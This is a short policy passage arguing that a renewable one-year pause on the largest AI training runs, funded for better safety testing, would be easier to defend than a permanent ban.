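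A precautionary halt is easiest to justify when the possible disaster is far worse than the harm from waiting, tests miss too many dangerous models, and most other capable developers stop too. Researchers would also have to use the time to improve the tests. A second year would be harder to defend if the first produced no better ones. An American halt in 2026 would not stop enough foreign developers, and experts disagree about how likely a disaster is. A one-year pause on the largest training runs, with money for testing and a vote required to renew it, would therefore be easier to defend than a permanent ban.
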